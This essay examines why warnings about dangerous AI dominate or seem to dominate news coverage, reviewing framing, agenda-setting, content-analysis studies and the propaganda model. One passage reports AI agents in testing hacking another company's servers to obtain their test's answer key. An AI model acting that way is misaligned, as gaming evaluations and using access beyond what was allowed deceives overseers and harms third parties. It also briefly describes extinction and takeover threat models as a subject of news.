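# Why warnings about dangerous AI get so much media coverage: elite control and other explanations

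## What does it mean to say that the "dangerous AI" message dominates the news?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been in the news regularly since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of that news is about danger. Reporters write about jobs that AI may take, frauds that criminals commit with it, software that discriminates, and the possibility that AI will kill everybody. In September 2026, talk of extinction made news worldwide after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned in protest from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot. A columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that almost every news site and cable show had covered the story.

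One popular explanation for the amount of coverage these warnings get is that powerful people want the public to fear AI and can make that happen. Other people point to newsroom habits, to what experts believe and what AI systems have done, or to what audiences like to read. Much of this argument makes no progress because its main terms are vague. "Dangerous" covers largely unrelated claims, "dominates" has at least four meanings, and "elites" refers to people who often fight one another in public.

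### Kinds of danger message

A danger message is any prominent claim in the news that AI threatens people. Most belong to one of four kinds:

- Extinction warnings: AI could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control from them.
- Misuse warnings: people will do serious damage with AI, for instance by designing a pathogen or automating cyberattacks.
- Warnings of job loss: AI will put large numbers of people out of work.
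- Reports of present harms: AI already causes, or someone says it causes, harms such as bias, fraud, surveillance and lost work.

These categories overlap. A forecast that office work will vanish is a warning about job loss, while a story about an illustrator who lost her clients last year reports job loss as a present harm. Extinction and misuse also overlap. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) divides doomsday scenarios into those where a self-improving AI ends up controlling people and those where a rogue state or a criminal uses AI as a weapon. Many researchers worry more about AI being used as a weapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, worked through an attack with AI-designed germs and still pictured humans running it. So "AI could kill us all" may mean that an AI does it or that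 a person uses AI to do it, and the two call for different precautions.

A claim that is true of one kind of danger message can easily be false of another. For example, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes something like the complaint that journalists exaggerate the danger of AI, but about extinction. Lennard objects that apocalyptic talk pulls attention away from data centres and AI weapons, and wants less alarm about extinction and more about these present harms, which is also a danger message.

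Companies' motives for promoting these stories also depend on the kind of danger. O'Connell (2026) argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that a product powerful enough to wipe out humanity must also be powerful enough to make its investors very rich. Even if this is right and AI companies do profit from extinction warnings, it gives them no reason to welcome a story about a biased hiring tool, or about the copyright settlement under which Anthropic owes O'Connell several thousand dollars. Corporate interest might therefore explain extinction headlines, but we would need separate evidence that it explains coverage of other AI dangers.

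### One event, three headlines

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and they were after the answer key to their test, as the NPR reporter Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, told listeners. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand. An editor could have put any of these invented headlines on the story:

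- "AI agents slip their leash and hack a company"
- "OpenAI dropped safeguards before its software hacked a company"
- "OpenAI's new models can crack a billion-dollar company"

All of these headlines fit the facts, but they frame them differently. In the standard definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to select parts of a perceived reality and make them more salient (easier to notice and remember), in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A reader of the "leash" headline will probably think the machines are the problem and that somebody should slow down. In the "dropped safeguards" headline, the problem is a careless company and the remedy might be a fine. A reader who owns shares may not see a problem at all in "Can crack a billion-dollar company".

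Such choices of wording can strongly affect people's decisions. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose one programme when its description said that 200 people would be saved, but only 22 percent chose it when the description said that 400 would die. Entman also called the frame of a news text "the imprint of power", because it shows who won the contest to define the story. That phrase suits people who suspect elite control of AI news, but Entman was describing a contest in which politicians and journalists all try to shape the frame.

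Agenda setting is a different kind of influence, affecting which issues people think are important rather than what they think about them. Any of the three headlines would signal to viewers that AI matters if it led the evening news. *The agenda-setting function of mass media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) is the classic study. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the key issues were, and compared the answers with the content of the news media those voters used. The issues voters named closely matched those in the news. McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

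A match between news coverage and public concern at one moment in one town cannot show which influenced the other, since editors may also follow their readers. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) reported in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* that, ten years and many studies later, researchers still disagreed about the direction of the effect. The same doubt applies whenever someone compares alarming articles about AI with a poll of worried citizens.

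Researchers measure how common each kind of story is with content analysis, in which they code a sample of news items by fixed rules and count the results. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied this method to 42,853 English-language articles from national news outlets in 27 countries. Each article dated from January 2022 to October 2024, contained at least one of 41 AI keywords, and had text the researchers could download. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified the articles that reported a negative impact of AI and summarised each impact in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these sentences by hand, adding categories such as "existential risks" for impacts the existing list didn't cover. GPT-4o sorted the rest.

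The two humans agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the model agreed with them much less, scoring 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The team therefore reported only the six categories in which the model caught at least 70 percent of the cases the humans had marked. The existential category includes extinction, but also wars and nuclear launches that follow a loss of control over AI.

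Coding rules can change the answer a good deal. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, uses a different scheme of seven categories. One of them, "safety and failures," combines extinction with ordinary failures and limitations, such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily. That category appeared in 20.0 percent of the American articles that reported harms. In the earlier study, where existential risk had its own category, the worldwide figure was 7.24 percent. The samples also differ, but using the "safety and failures" figure to measure extinction talk would badly overstate how common it is.

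### Four meanings of "dominate"

In the strictest sense, the message dominates the news if it appears in a large share of all AI stories, including those about product launches, share prices and school policies. By this measure, extinction was a small subject in the years that Allaham and colleagues covered. Existential risk appeared in 7.24 percent of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm. That is roughly 1,180 articles, or about 2.8 percent of all 42,853 AI articles.

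People may instead mean the share of risk stories, which is 7.24 percent for existential risk. What the researchers called societal risks, mainly economic harm and the use of AI to deceive, dominated the risk stories, appearing in 50.6 percent of them. The two percentages for existential risk describe the same articles, so a writer can make the subject look bigger or smaller by changing the denominator. Neither figure shows how common such stories are in September 2026, because the sample stops almost two years earlier.

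Prominence depends on front-page placement, broadcast time and length. McCombs and Shaw observed that readers judge an issue's importance from the amount of information in a story and from its position, so one lead story can outweigh many short items on inside pages. Entman criticised content analysts for adding up positive and negative messages as if all were equally noticeable. The columnist's remark about news sites and cable shows is a claim about prominence, as is O'Connell's observation that the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* were both running headlines about the end of humanity. These impressions have some value because they come from people who follow the news closely, but they are not counts. The counts are also an imperfect guide to prominence, because Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted. Paywalls were the main reason,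 so some of the most influential papers are probably underrepresented.

Another measure is reach on social media. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Users shared the posts and X's software spread them, with no editor involved. Some of those 100 million people presumably scrolled past. Reach can turn into prominence within a day, once newsrooms decide that a post with such an audience is itself news.

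Two people can therefore disagree about whether extinction "dominates" and both be right, if one remembers a week of television in September 2026 and the other has counted three years of articles. The choice of meaning also affects which explanations are plausible. A newspaper's owner might be able to put a story on the front page, but would find it much harder to get 100 million people to look at a stranger's post.

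### Which elites?

An elite is a group of people with unusual power over public life. In arguments about AI coverage the word usually refers to one of these groups:

- Media owners, who appoint the people who run newsrooms. They are central to the propaganda model of Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky, a theory that ownership, advertising and other filters tilt the news towards elite interests.
- AI companies and their executives, who supply reporters with interviews, announcements and alarming test results.
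- Philanthropic donors, who pay for research, for campaigns and for some journalism.
- Officials and politicians, whose statements count as news more or less automatically.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

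The groups also want different things, as do members of the same group. Within a few days in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and President Trump played down the need for government checks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, who agree on very little, spoke at the same Washington gathering about AI going rogue. The claim that "elites want AI to be feared" is too vague to test against these events, while a narrower claim, such as "AI companies want extinction warnings on the front page", could at least be shown to be false.

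### How extinction warnings reached the front page

People warned about dangerous AI long before there was an AI industry. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, gave a similar warning within the decade. For a long time the idea appeared mainly in specialist writing and science fiction. In the mid-2010s, O'Connell found a small, vocal group of believers whose figurehead was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explained how a machine far cleverer than people might destroy them as a side effect of pursuing a badly chosen goal, such as making paper clips, his best-known example. The idea reached general news that same year, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race and Musk likened work on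 AI to summoning a demon. Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, gathered about 80 guests for a discussion centred on Bostrom's ideas. The guests included co-founders of the AI company DeepMind and three people who would later help found OpenAI, according to Reporter.gr's *Έτσι θα τελειώσει ο κόσμος;*, a Greek summary of *Washington Post* reporting.

After ChatGPT, the warnings came from the companies themselves. No executives of the major AI companies supported the March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. But in May, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement drew suspicion at once, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology*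 (2023) repeated a columnist's view that apocalyptic talk was good marketing for Altman. The case of one researcher, Evan Hubinger, shows most clearly how far the audience had grown by September 2026. In a 2022 talk, while at a little-known nonprofit, Hubinger predicted that an AI which believed it could kill us would do so, and few people noticed. Four years later, as a team leader at Anthropic, he backed Coxon in a post that put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The post drew tens of millions of views, and the controversy reached the major television bulletins, as Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;* recounts. Hubinger's message had barely changed, but by then he worked for a famous company, AI agents had broken into real servers, and the public was more anxious about AI.

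### The rival explanations

Each of the main explanations fits in a sentence.

- Elite control: the danger message is prominent because a powerful group wants it to be and can make it so, as when Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself".
- Newsroom incentives: reporters and editors choose frightening stories out of professional habit and commercial pressure, without anyone directing them.
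- Expert opinion and events: the warnings get coverage because many people who build or study AI are worried and because AI systems have done alarming things, which is how Brumfiel explained the September warnings to NPR's listeners.
- Audience demand: people seek out stories of technological doom, for which, in the words of Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), demand is "much greater than the supply".

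## Does the danger message really dominate coverage of AI?

Each of these explanations assumes that warnings about AI get an unusual amount of coverage. But researchers began counting AI stories years before ChatGPT, and in most samples that end before 2026, journalists gave the benefits of AI more attention than its harms. When they did write about harms, they usually wrote about lost jobs, deception, privacy or discrimination, and only occasionally about extinction. Nobody seems to have published a count of extinction stories that includes September 2026.

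### Coverage before ChatGPT

For a long time newspapers treated AI largely as a business story. Chuan, Tsai and Cho examined 399 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* in 2019. Most of the stories ran in the business and technology sections and usually framed AI in terms of productivity and profit, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes. The same review describes a German study in which 86 percent of 2,240 articles from three national newspapers between 2016 and 2021 framed AI positively. In *Media Representations of Artificial Intelligence*, Brause and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 studies from various countries and also found that coverage was mostly positive and mostly about economics.

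AI researchers have long complained that the press is biased against AI, and they have often blamed the public's fears on journalists and their fondness for pictures from the *Terminator* films. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested this complaint with sentiment analysis, which uses software to score how positive or negative a text's language is. They analyzed news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim of negative bias. But sentiment analysis is a crude tool for this purpose, because an enthusiastic article about an AI weapon gets a positive score, and an average over six decades can hide a few years of alarming coverage.

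People reading whole articles can make finer distinctions. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied coverage in the same three American newspapers from July 2021 to June 2022. They kept the 208 articles that had AI in the title or first paragraph and that the ProQuest news database listed under AI as a main subject. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it gave more weight to the benefits of AI or to its risks, problems and failures. Agreement among the students was high, generally above 0.80 out of 1.

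Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. Benefits led only because of the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits led there by 58 percent to 27, while costs led by 46 percent to 34 in the other two papers combined. Whether "the elite press" was positive about AI that year therefore depends on how many business stories the sample includes.

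Even the negative articles were seldom warnings. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53 percent of all articles, was that AI doesn't work very well. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight came next at 27 percent, then bias and inequality at 25 percent. Mass job loss came up in five of the 208 articles, and the threat to humanity's existence in only a few. In a typical critical piece, a *New York Times* reporter presented Watson, the IBM system that was supposed to transform medicine and much else, as a lesson in hubris. A story about a failed product is negative, but it makes an AI takeover seem less likely. Any study that reports only the share of "negative" articles counts such stories together with warnings about dangerous AI.

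Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether the people quoted in an article had a stake in the AI product it discussed. They counted university researchers who were developing the system as having a stake.

| Who the article quotes | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
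| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

So coverage was much more positive when developers and vendors were the only sources. The choice of subject may explain part of this. A reporter writing about a new hospital scanner will naturally call the people who built it, while one writing about a wrongful arrest has less reason to, and the two stories would differ in tone whoever was quoted. Developers also didn't fully control the result. In the 21 percent of developer-only articles that still stressed costs, the journalists had added their own criticism. This happened in 38 percent of developer-only articles at the *New York Times* and 7 percent at the *Wall Street Journal*.

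The table does not fit the elite control explanation well. In 2021 and 2022, articles that relied entirely on AI developers mostly carried good news, which looks like ordinary promotion. Politicians and officials appeared in 35 articles, and 63 percent of those stressed costs. An AI company could still have found later that extinction warnings served it better than product stories.

### The tone since ChatGPT

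The number of AI stories in the three newspapers rose sharply in 2023, but researchers disagree about how the tone changed. Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies that found more emphasis on risk than before and one that found positive coverage still dominant. They note that most studies of this period cover only headlines or parts of articles. They suspect that the press amplified "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's future abilities with predictions of catastrophe. Their own sample ends five months too early to test this.

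Three more recent counts all found more positive than negative coverage:

- *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint on 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3 percent as positive and 5.1 percent as negative. That leaves about three-quarters neutral.
- Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) summarises a study of 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets during 2025, of which 57 percent were positive. Carma sells media measurement to companies.
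- Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports a hand-coded sample of 498 articles, 47 percent of them positive. These were all about AI in Danish companies, a subject that probably favours success stories.

The positive shares range from 18 to 57 percent, mostly reflecting differences in the unit of analysis. A headline such as "OpenAI releases new model" is neutral, though the article may be glowing. In Carma's data, optimism came in bursts around product launches, conferences and large investments, and coverage of investment was 69 percent positive. Carma also compared coverage with audiences' reported feelings and concluded that the media overstated how anxious people were about AI in more than half of the countries. These findings are compatible, since most AI stories may be positive while the minority about fear exaggerate how afraid people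 are.

These figures don't compare coverage of AI with coverage of other subjects. If a third of AI stories are negative, that could reflect hostility to AI or just what news is like. Piper and Pearman (2026) made the comparison in *The Many Morals of AI*, using 12 large English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They collected articles from January 2022 to 9 September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and used GPT-4o to pick out the 8,924 that were really about AI. From the rejected articles, they drew 1,000 per region as a comparison group. GPT-4o and a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged whether each article was negative, neutral or positive.

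In the North American outlets, an AI story had an estimated 33.1 percent chance of being negative, compared with 40.8 percent for the comparison stories. These newspapers are negative in general, and they were somewhat less negative about AI than about other subjects. In the other three regions, the chance for an AI story was only 12.8 to 14.7 percent. However, the comparison group isn't a fair cross-section of the news, because every article in it had matched the search for "AI" in some way, for example by mentioning Air India.

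Piper and Pearman also asked the two models to state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to two or three keywords. North American morals used words like "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed" more often than morals from elsewhere, and "prosperity", "progress" and "collaboration" less often. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America, or 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were. They conclude that the caution mostly reflects a wider habit of negative storytelling, but that tone alone doesn't explain all of it.

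The adjustment probably overstates the case a little. If a reporter writes a negative article because AI worries her, correcting for the article's tone removes some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure. The simpler comparison between AI stories and other stories doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion. North American newspapers are at least as negative about other things, which is evidence against the view that they are trying to make people afraid of AI in particular.

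The negativity also varied by topic. North American AI stories that touched on politics were the most negative, followed by those about media, entertainment and law, while stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more positive.

### Drama rather than hype

Tone scores cannot easily classify a story that presents AI as both marvellous and terrifying. João Magalhães and Rik Smit read coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and rejected the idea that journalists had simply hyped the technology. The summary in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a recurring message of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI will transform society whatever anyone does, but nobody knows how it will turn out. Magalhães and Smit call the result a drama in which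 governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology, and journalists take part as well as report. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change.

Magalhães thinks this way of telling the story has helped the large technology companies, because it presents their product as unstoppable and leaves little room for people who want to stop it. If that is right, frightening and flattering coverage can serve the same interest, and counting positive and negative stories reveals little about who benefits. But this argument is about the effects of the coverage and doesn't establish why journalists write about AI as inevitable. They might do so because a company persuaded them to, because the experts they call believe it, or because suspense holds a reader's attention. We also can't tell how common such stories are from an interpretation of three newspapers.

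### Which dangers reporters write about

In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, still the widest count of AI harms in the news, 62 percent of the AI articles sampled reported no negative impact. The rest fell into the categories below. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an article could fall into several categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
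|---|---|---|
| Societal | lost jobs, election disinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights | privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, damage to self-image | 14.2% |
| Content safety | sexual deepfakes, abusive text | 8.3% |
| Existential | extinction, war after a loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

Economic harm alone appeared in about a quarter of these articles, three and a half times as many as existential risk did. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the media seemed more concerned with harms people could already see than with public figures' predictions about superintelligence.

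The rank of fifth out of six is inexact because it leaves out six other categories that GPT-4o identified too unreliably. In some of the ranked categories, human coders judged that roughly a third of the harms GPT-4o had assigned belonged elsewhere. The figure of 7.2 percent could easily be off by a point or two, but it would have to be seven times as high to match the figure for societal harm.

Existential risk was most common in the European and Middle Eastern outlets, at 9.0 percent of articles reporting harm, and below average in North America, at 6.7 percent. If American AI companies were pushing extinction stories into the press, one would expect them to have the most success at home. The figures are therefore evidence against that idea, but weak evidence, because newspapers everywhere report what Americans say. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the regions may have looked so alike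 because the technology industry influences coverage across the English-speaking press, or because journalists everywhere share the same sense of what makes news. Their counts are consistent with either explanation.

Coverage varied somewhat with an outlet's politics. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, the team found existential risk in 9.1 percent of harm articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent from left-wing ones. In Oceania the figure for right-wing outlets reached 23.1 percent, but the sample contained very few such outlets.

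The second study by Allaham and colleagues looks more closely at national and political differences. It covers 12,385 articles from the same period that reported harm in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It did this much better than in the 27-country study, scoring 0.90 against human judgements of 300 harms.

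The most prominent danger varied among the six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes lost jobs and inequality, appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles but 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. In Britain and Australia the most common category was deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, at 38.0 and 38.6 percent. Misuse got the least attention in American outlets, at 31.1 percent. The category that contains extinction, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", did not come first in any of the six countries.

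Within the United States, right-wing outlets reported misuse in 43.1 percent of their harm articles, compared with 36.2 percent for left-wing outlets. They also reported discrimination or toxic content more often, in 36.1 percent of harm articles compared with 24.9 percent, but the two sides meant different things by discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots that disfavour conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police arrested because a facial recognition system had misidentified her.

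Outlets also split over safety. Left-wing outlets tended to stress that the systems were unreliable and their guardrails crude, while right-wing outlets focused on machines powerful enough to wipe out humanity. The researchers based this observation on examples they read, not on a count. Still, it seems unlikely that one group orchestrated both messages, since the first implies that AI is overrated and the second that it is too powerful to control. Each outlet is probably fitting AI into the story it already tells about the world, which may suit the elites on its own side.

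Opinion pages may give more room to extinction than news pages do. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, classified 74 opinion articles by their main argument. Eleven (15 percent) were about long-term risk, 31 were about short-term risk, and 32 made no argument about risk. The share for long-term risk is several times that of existential risk in the 27-country sample, though 11 articles are too few to support a firm conclusion. After ChatGPT appeared, articles about short-term risk increased fastest.

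### How extinction can be rare and still fill the front pages

These low percentages don't refute people who remember seeing extinction everywhere. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose a country's ten daily newspapers together run 20,000 stories about AI in a year. Of these, 1,800 are mainly about risk, including 180 about extinction. When a well-known researcher resigns with a dramatic warning, the papers run 60 of the extinction stories in one week, and 40 of that week's 70 front pages carry one. The other 120 extinction stories appear on inside pages over the remaining 51 weeks, two or three a week across all ten papers.

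| Invented measure | Extinction stories | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI stories in the year | 180 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
| Stories mainly about AI risk in the year | 180 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Front pages in the week of the resignation | 40 | 70 | 57% |
| Front pages in the whole year | 40 | 3,650 | 1.1% |

A researcher should expect only four or five stories about extinction in a random sample of 500 of the year's AI stories. The last row shows that even counting front pages makes the subject look negligible if the period is long enough.

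The definition of a risk story matters as much as the period. In the example, risk stories are those *mainly* about risk, but Allaham and colleagues included every article that reported any harm, even in passing. If the invented newspapers had mentioned some harm in 7,600 of their 20,000 stories, close to the real proportion in the 27-country study, counting all of those as risk stories would lower extinction's share from 10 percent to 2.4 percent, even though the coverage was the same.

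Coverage of existential risk may well have come in bursts. The 27-country study found an average of 35 articles a month on the subject across 157 outlets, but the published figures are totals for the whole period, so they don't show how coverage changed from month to month. If a large part of those articles appeared around the open letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement that May, readers at the time would have seen more of them than the average suggests.

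### What the studies cannot show

The samples are older than the publication dates suggest. *Disappointment or hype?*, for instance, appeared in January 2026 but describes press coverage from before ChatGPT existed.

| Study | Material | Sample ends |
|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US dailies | June 2022 |
| Magalhães and Smit (University of Manchester) | three newspapers in three countries | September 2023 |
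| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 AI articles and 4,000 others, four regions | September 2024 |
| Allaham and colleagues, first study | 42,853 articles, 27 countries | October 2024 |
| Allaham and colleagues, second study | 31,252 articles, six countries | October 2024 |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | July 2025 |
| Carma | 12,000 articles, 37 markets | December 2025 |
| Constructive Institute | 498 articles, Denmark | December 2025 |

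Of these, only the first study by Allaham and colleagues gives a percentage for existential risk, so the best figure for coverage of extinction ends in October 2024. The counts that run through 2025 measure tone. All of them end before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and the September resignation that set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. Coverage may already have been changing by then. In a later report, Carma found that scrutiny of AI had intensified, even as positive stories increasingly portrayed it as a practical business tool.

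The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated database run by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is the closest thing to a current count of danger news. It gathers news reports of harm that AI has caused or could plausibly cause, and by 10 November 2026 it held nearly 19,000 incidents and hazards. That day's entries give an idea of ordinary danger news two months after the panic. They include fake influencers who promoted scams in Serbia, 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and a fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge a £154 million takeover bid.

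The OECD notes on the monitor's page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is the denominator problem again, since the number of alarming stories can rise every month while their share of the total falls. The note is undated and may be older than September. A separate OECD analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining attention and others are losing it, so there is no single trend even for concrete harms. The monitor is also a poor guide to extinction warnings because it tracks events and specific hazards, and a researcher's opinion that AI may kill everyone doesn't necessarily count as either.

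Even with fresher data, these studies would miss the television bulletins, podcasts and social media posts through which many people heard about the extinction risk, because they mainly cover written news. Most of the large ones are also limited to English. Piper and Pearman, like Vicsek and colleagues, avoided the paywall problem by using commercial archives that include subscription newspapers, but both teams covered only a few titles.

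Article counts also can't show why editors ran the stories. The low numbers for extinction up to 2024 are evidence against the claim that a powerful group had already made it the main AI story by then. They are compatible with a group that tried and failed, one that succeeded for a week at a time, or no such group at all. To fill the largest gap, someone would have to go through the archives of a few dozen outlets for August to October 2026, code extinction separately from other harms, and record where in the paper or broadcast each story ran.

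## What does the elite control explanation claim, and how far do owners shape news in general?

People usually voice the elite control explanation as a suspicion that somebody powerful wants us scared. It is easier to test as an argument with three premises:

- Power: some elite can shape what the news says.
- Motive: that elite wants people to fear AI.
- Use: that elite used its power to make people fear AI, and the danger message is prominent as a result.

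All three have to be true of the same group. Suppose newspaper owners could put any story on the front page but didn't care about AI, while a few donors badly wanted warnings about extinction there but couldn't get them in. Power and motive would both exist, but neither group would be controlling AI coverage.

Doubts about the premises also compound. Someone might be 70 percent confident that the power exists, 70 percent confident that the motive exists if the power does, and 70 percent confident that the power is used if both exist. That person should be only about 34 percent confident in the whole explanation (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

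Most of the evidence about elites' power over the news comes from coverage of subjects other than AI, because researchers have studied media owners for decades. The best-known theory of how owners and other elites shape the news is the propaganda model.

### The five filters

In *Manufacturing Consent*, Herman and Chomsky (1988) argue that news from privately owned media tends to suit the government and big business, even with no censor and plenty of competition. They attribute this to five filters that news passes through: ownership, advertising, sourcing, flak and ideology.

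Ownership matters because owners set the general aims and choose the top managers. Mass media belong to rich people and large companies because reaching a large audience is expensive. In 1837, starting a national weekly newspaper in Britain cost less than £1,000. The Sunday Express, launched in 1918, spent over £2 million before it broke even. Some owners also have other businesses that the news could damage. When Herman and Chomsky were writing, General Electric owned the television network NBC and had large interests in weapons and nuclear power.

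Advertisers influence which outlets survive. Advertising lets a newspaper charge readers less than the paper costs to produce, so newspapers with little advertising struggle to compete. Britain's Daily Herald had 4.7 million readers in its last year, almost twice as many as the Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian combined. But its readers were overwhelmingly working-class, and advertisers wanted people with more money to spend. It had 8.1 percent of national daily circulation but only 3.5 percent of the advertising revenue.

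Sourcing is about who supplies reporters with material. Reporters need a steady flow of news from people they can quote without much checking, and governments and corporations can afford to provide it. Around 1980 the US Air Force reported issuing 45,000 news releases, not counting another 615,000 for hometown newspapers. Herman and Chomsky calculated that the 45,000 were about 150 times the combined output of two large critics of the Pentagon, a Quaker organisation and a council of churches. Wealthy institutions can also supply experts by funding think tanks whose staff are always available for interviews.

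Flak is Herman and Chomsky's word for hostile reactions to the news, such as complaints, lawsuits, boycotts and threats from politicians. Anyone can complain, but it takes resources to produce flak that is expensive for a broadcaster. Accuracy in Media, a group that attacked news organisations from the right, increased its income from $5,000 in 1971 to $1.5 million by the early 1980s, with contributions from at least eight oil companies.

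The ideological filter was originally anticommunism, which made accusations against communist states easy to print and made doubts about those accusations look disloyal. In an introduction to the 2002 edition, Herman and Chomsky argued that the collapse of the Soviet Union may have weakened this filter, but a growing faith in markets made up for it.

Herman and Chomsky tested the model mainly by comparing the coverage of similar events. If the filters work, American media should cover the victims of enemy governments more than the victims of friendly ones. In 1984 agents of communist Poland murdered a priest, Jerzy Popieluszko. The American media gave him more coverage than a hundred religious victims in US-allied Latin American states combined, even though eight of the hundred were US citizens.

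### Why the model needs no conspiracy

Herman and Chomsky think owners normally get their way because they select "right-thinking personnel" and because journalists absorb their institution's priorities. The theory therefore doesn't require anyone to dictate headlines to a newsroom.

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper owner who thinks attacks on banks are irresponsible appoints an editor with similar views. The editor promotes reporters whose judgement she trusts. A new reporter proposes three stories about a bank's misconduct. The paper cuts each one to a paragraph on page 14, so the reporter's fourth proposal is about something else. After a few years, the editor no longer has to reject such stories because no one suggests them, and everyone at the paper can truthfully say that the owner never told them what to write.

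Some owners intervene directly. *Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) describes research on the letters between Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, and his top editor, Turner Catledge. Between 1956 and 1962, Sulzberger sent Catledge 156 suggestions for stories, roughly two a month. Catledge sometimes passed Sulzberger's memos on to the staff as his own, so a reporter could have carried out the owner's wishes without knowing it.

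Critics called the propaganda model a conspiracy theory. Herman, one of its creators, replied in *The Propaganda Model* (2003) that it describes a "guided market system", in which many separate businesses respond to similar incentives and share similar beliefs. He also considered it pointless to ask what journalists and owners intend, since nobody can measure intentions.

If Herman is right, a believer in elite control can rely on weaker premises than the three above. The motive premise becomes the claim that fear of AI serves an elite's interests, whether or not anyone in the elite has thought about it. The use premise becomes the claim that the filters let frightening AI stories through and hold others back. This version doesn't require a secret meeting, but it still requires fear of AI to serve the elite's interests, because Herman says a propaganda campaign can only happen when it suits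 the people who control the filters.

### When the owner's money is at stake

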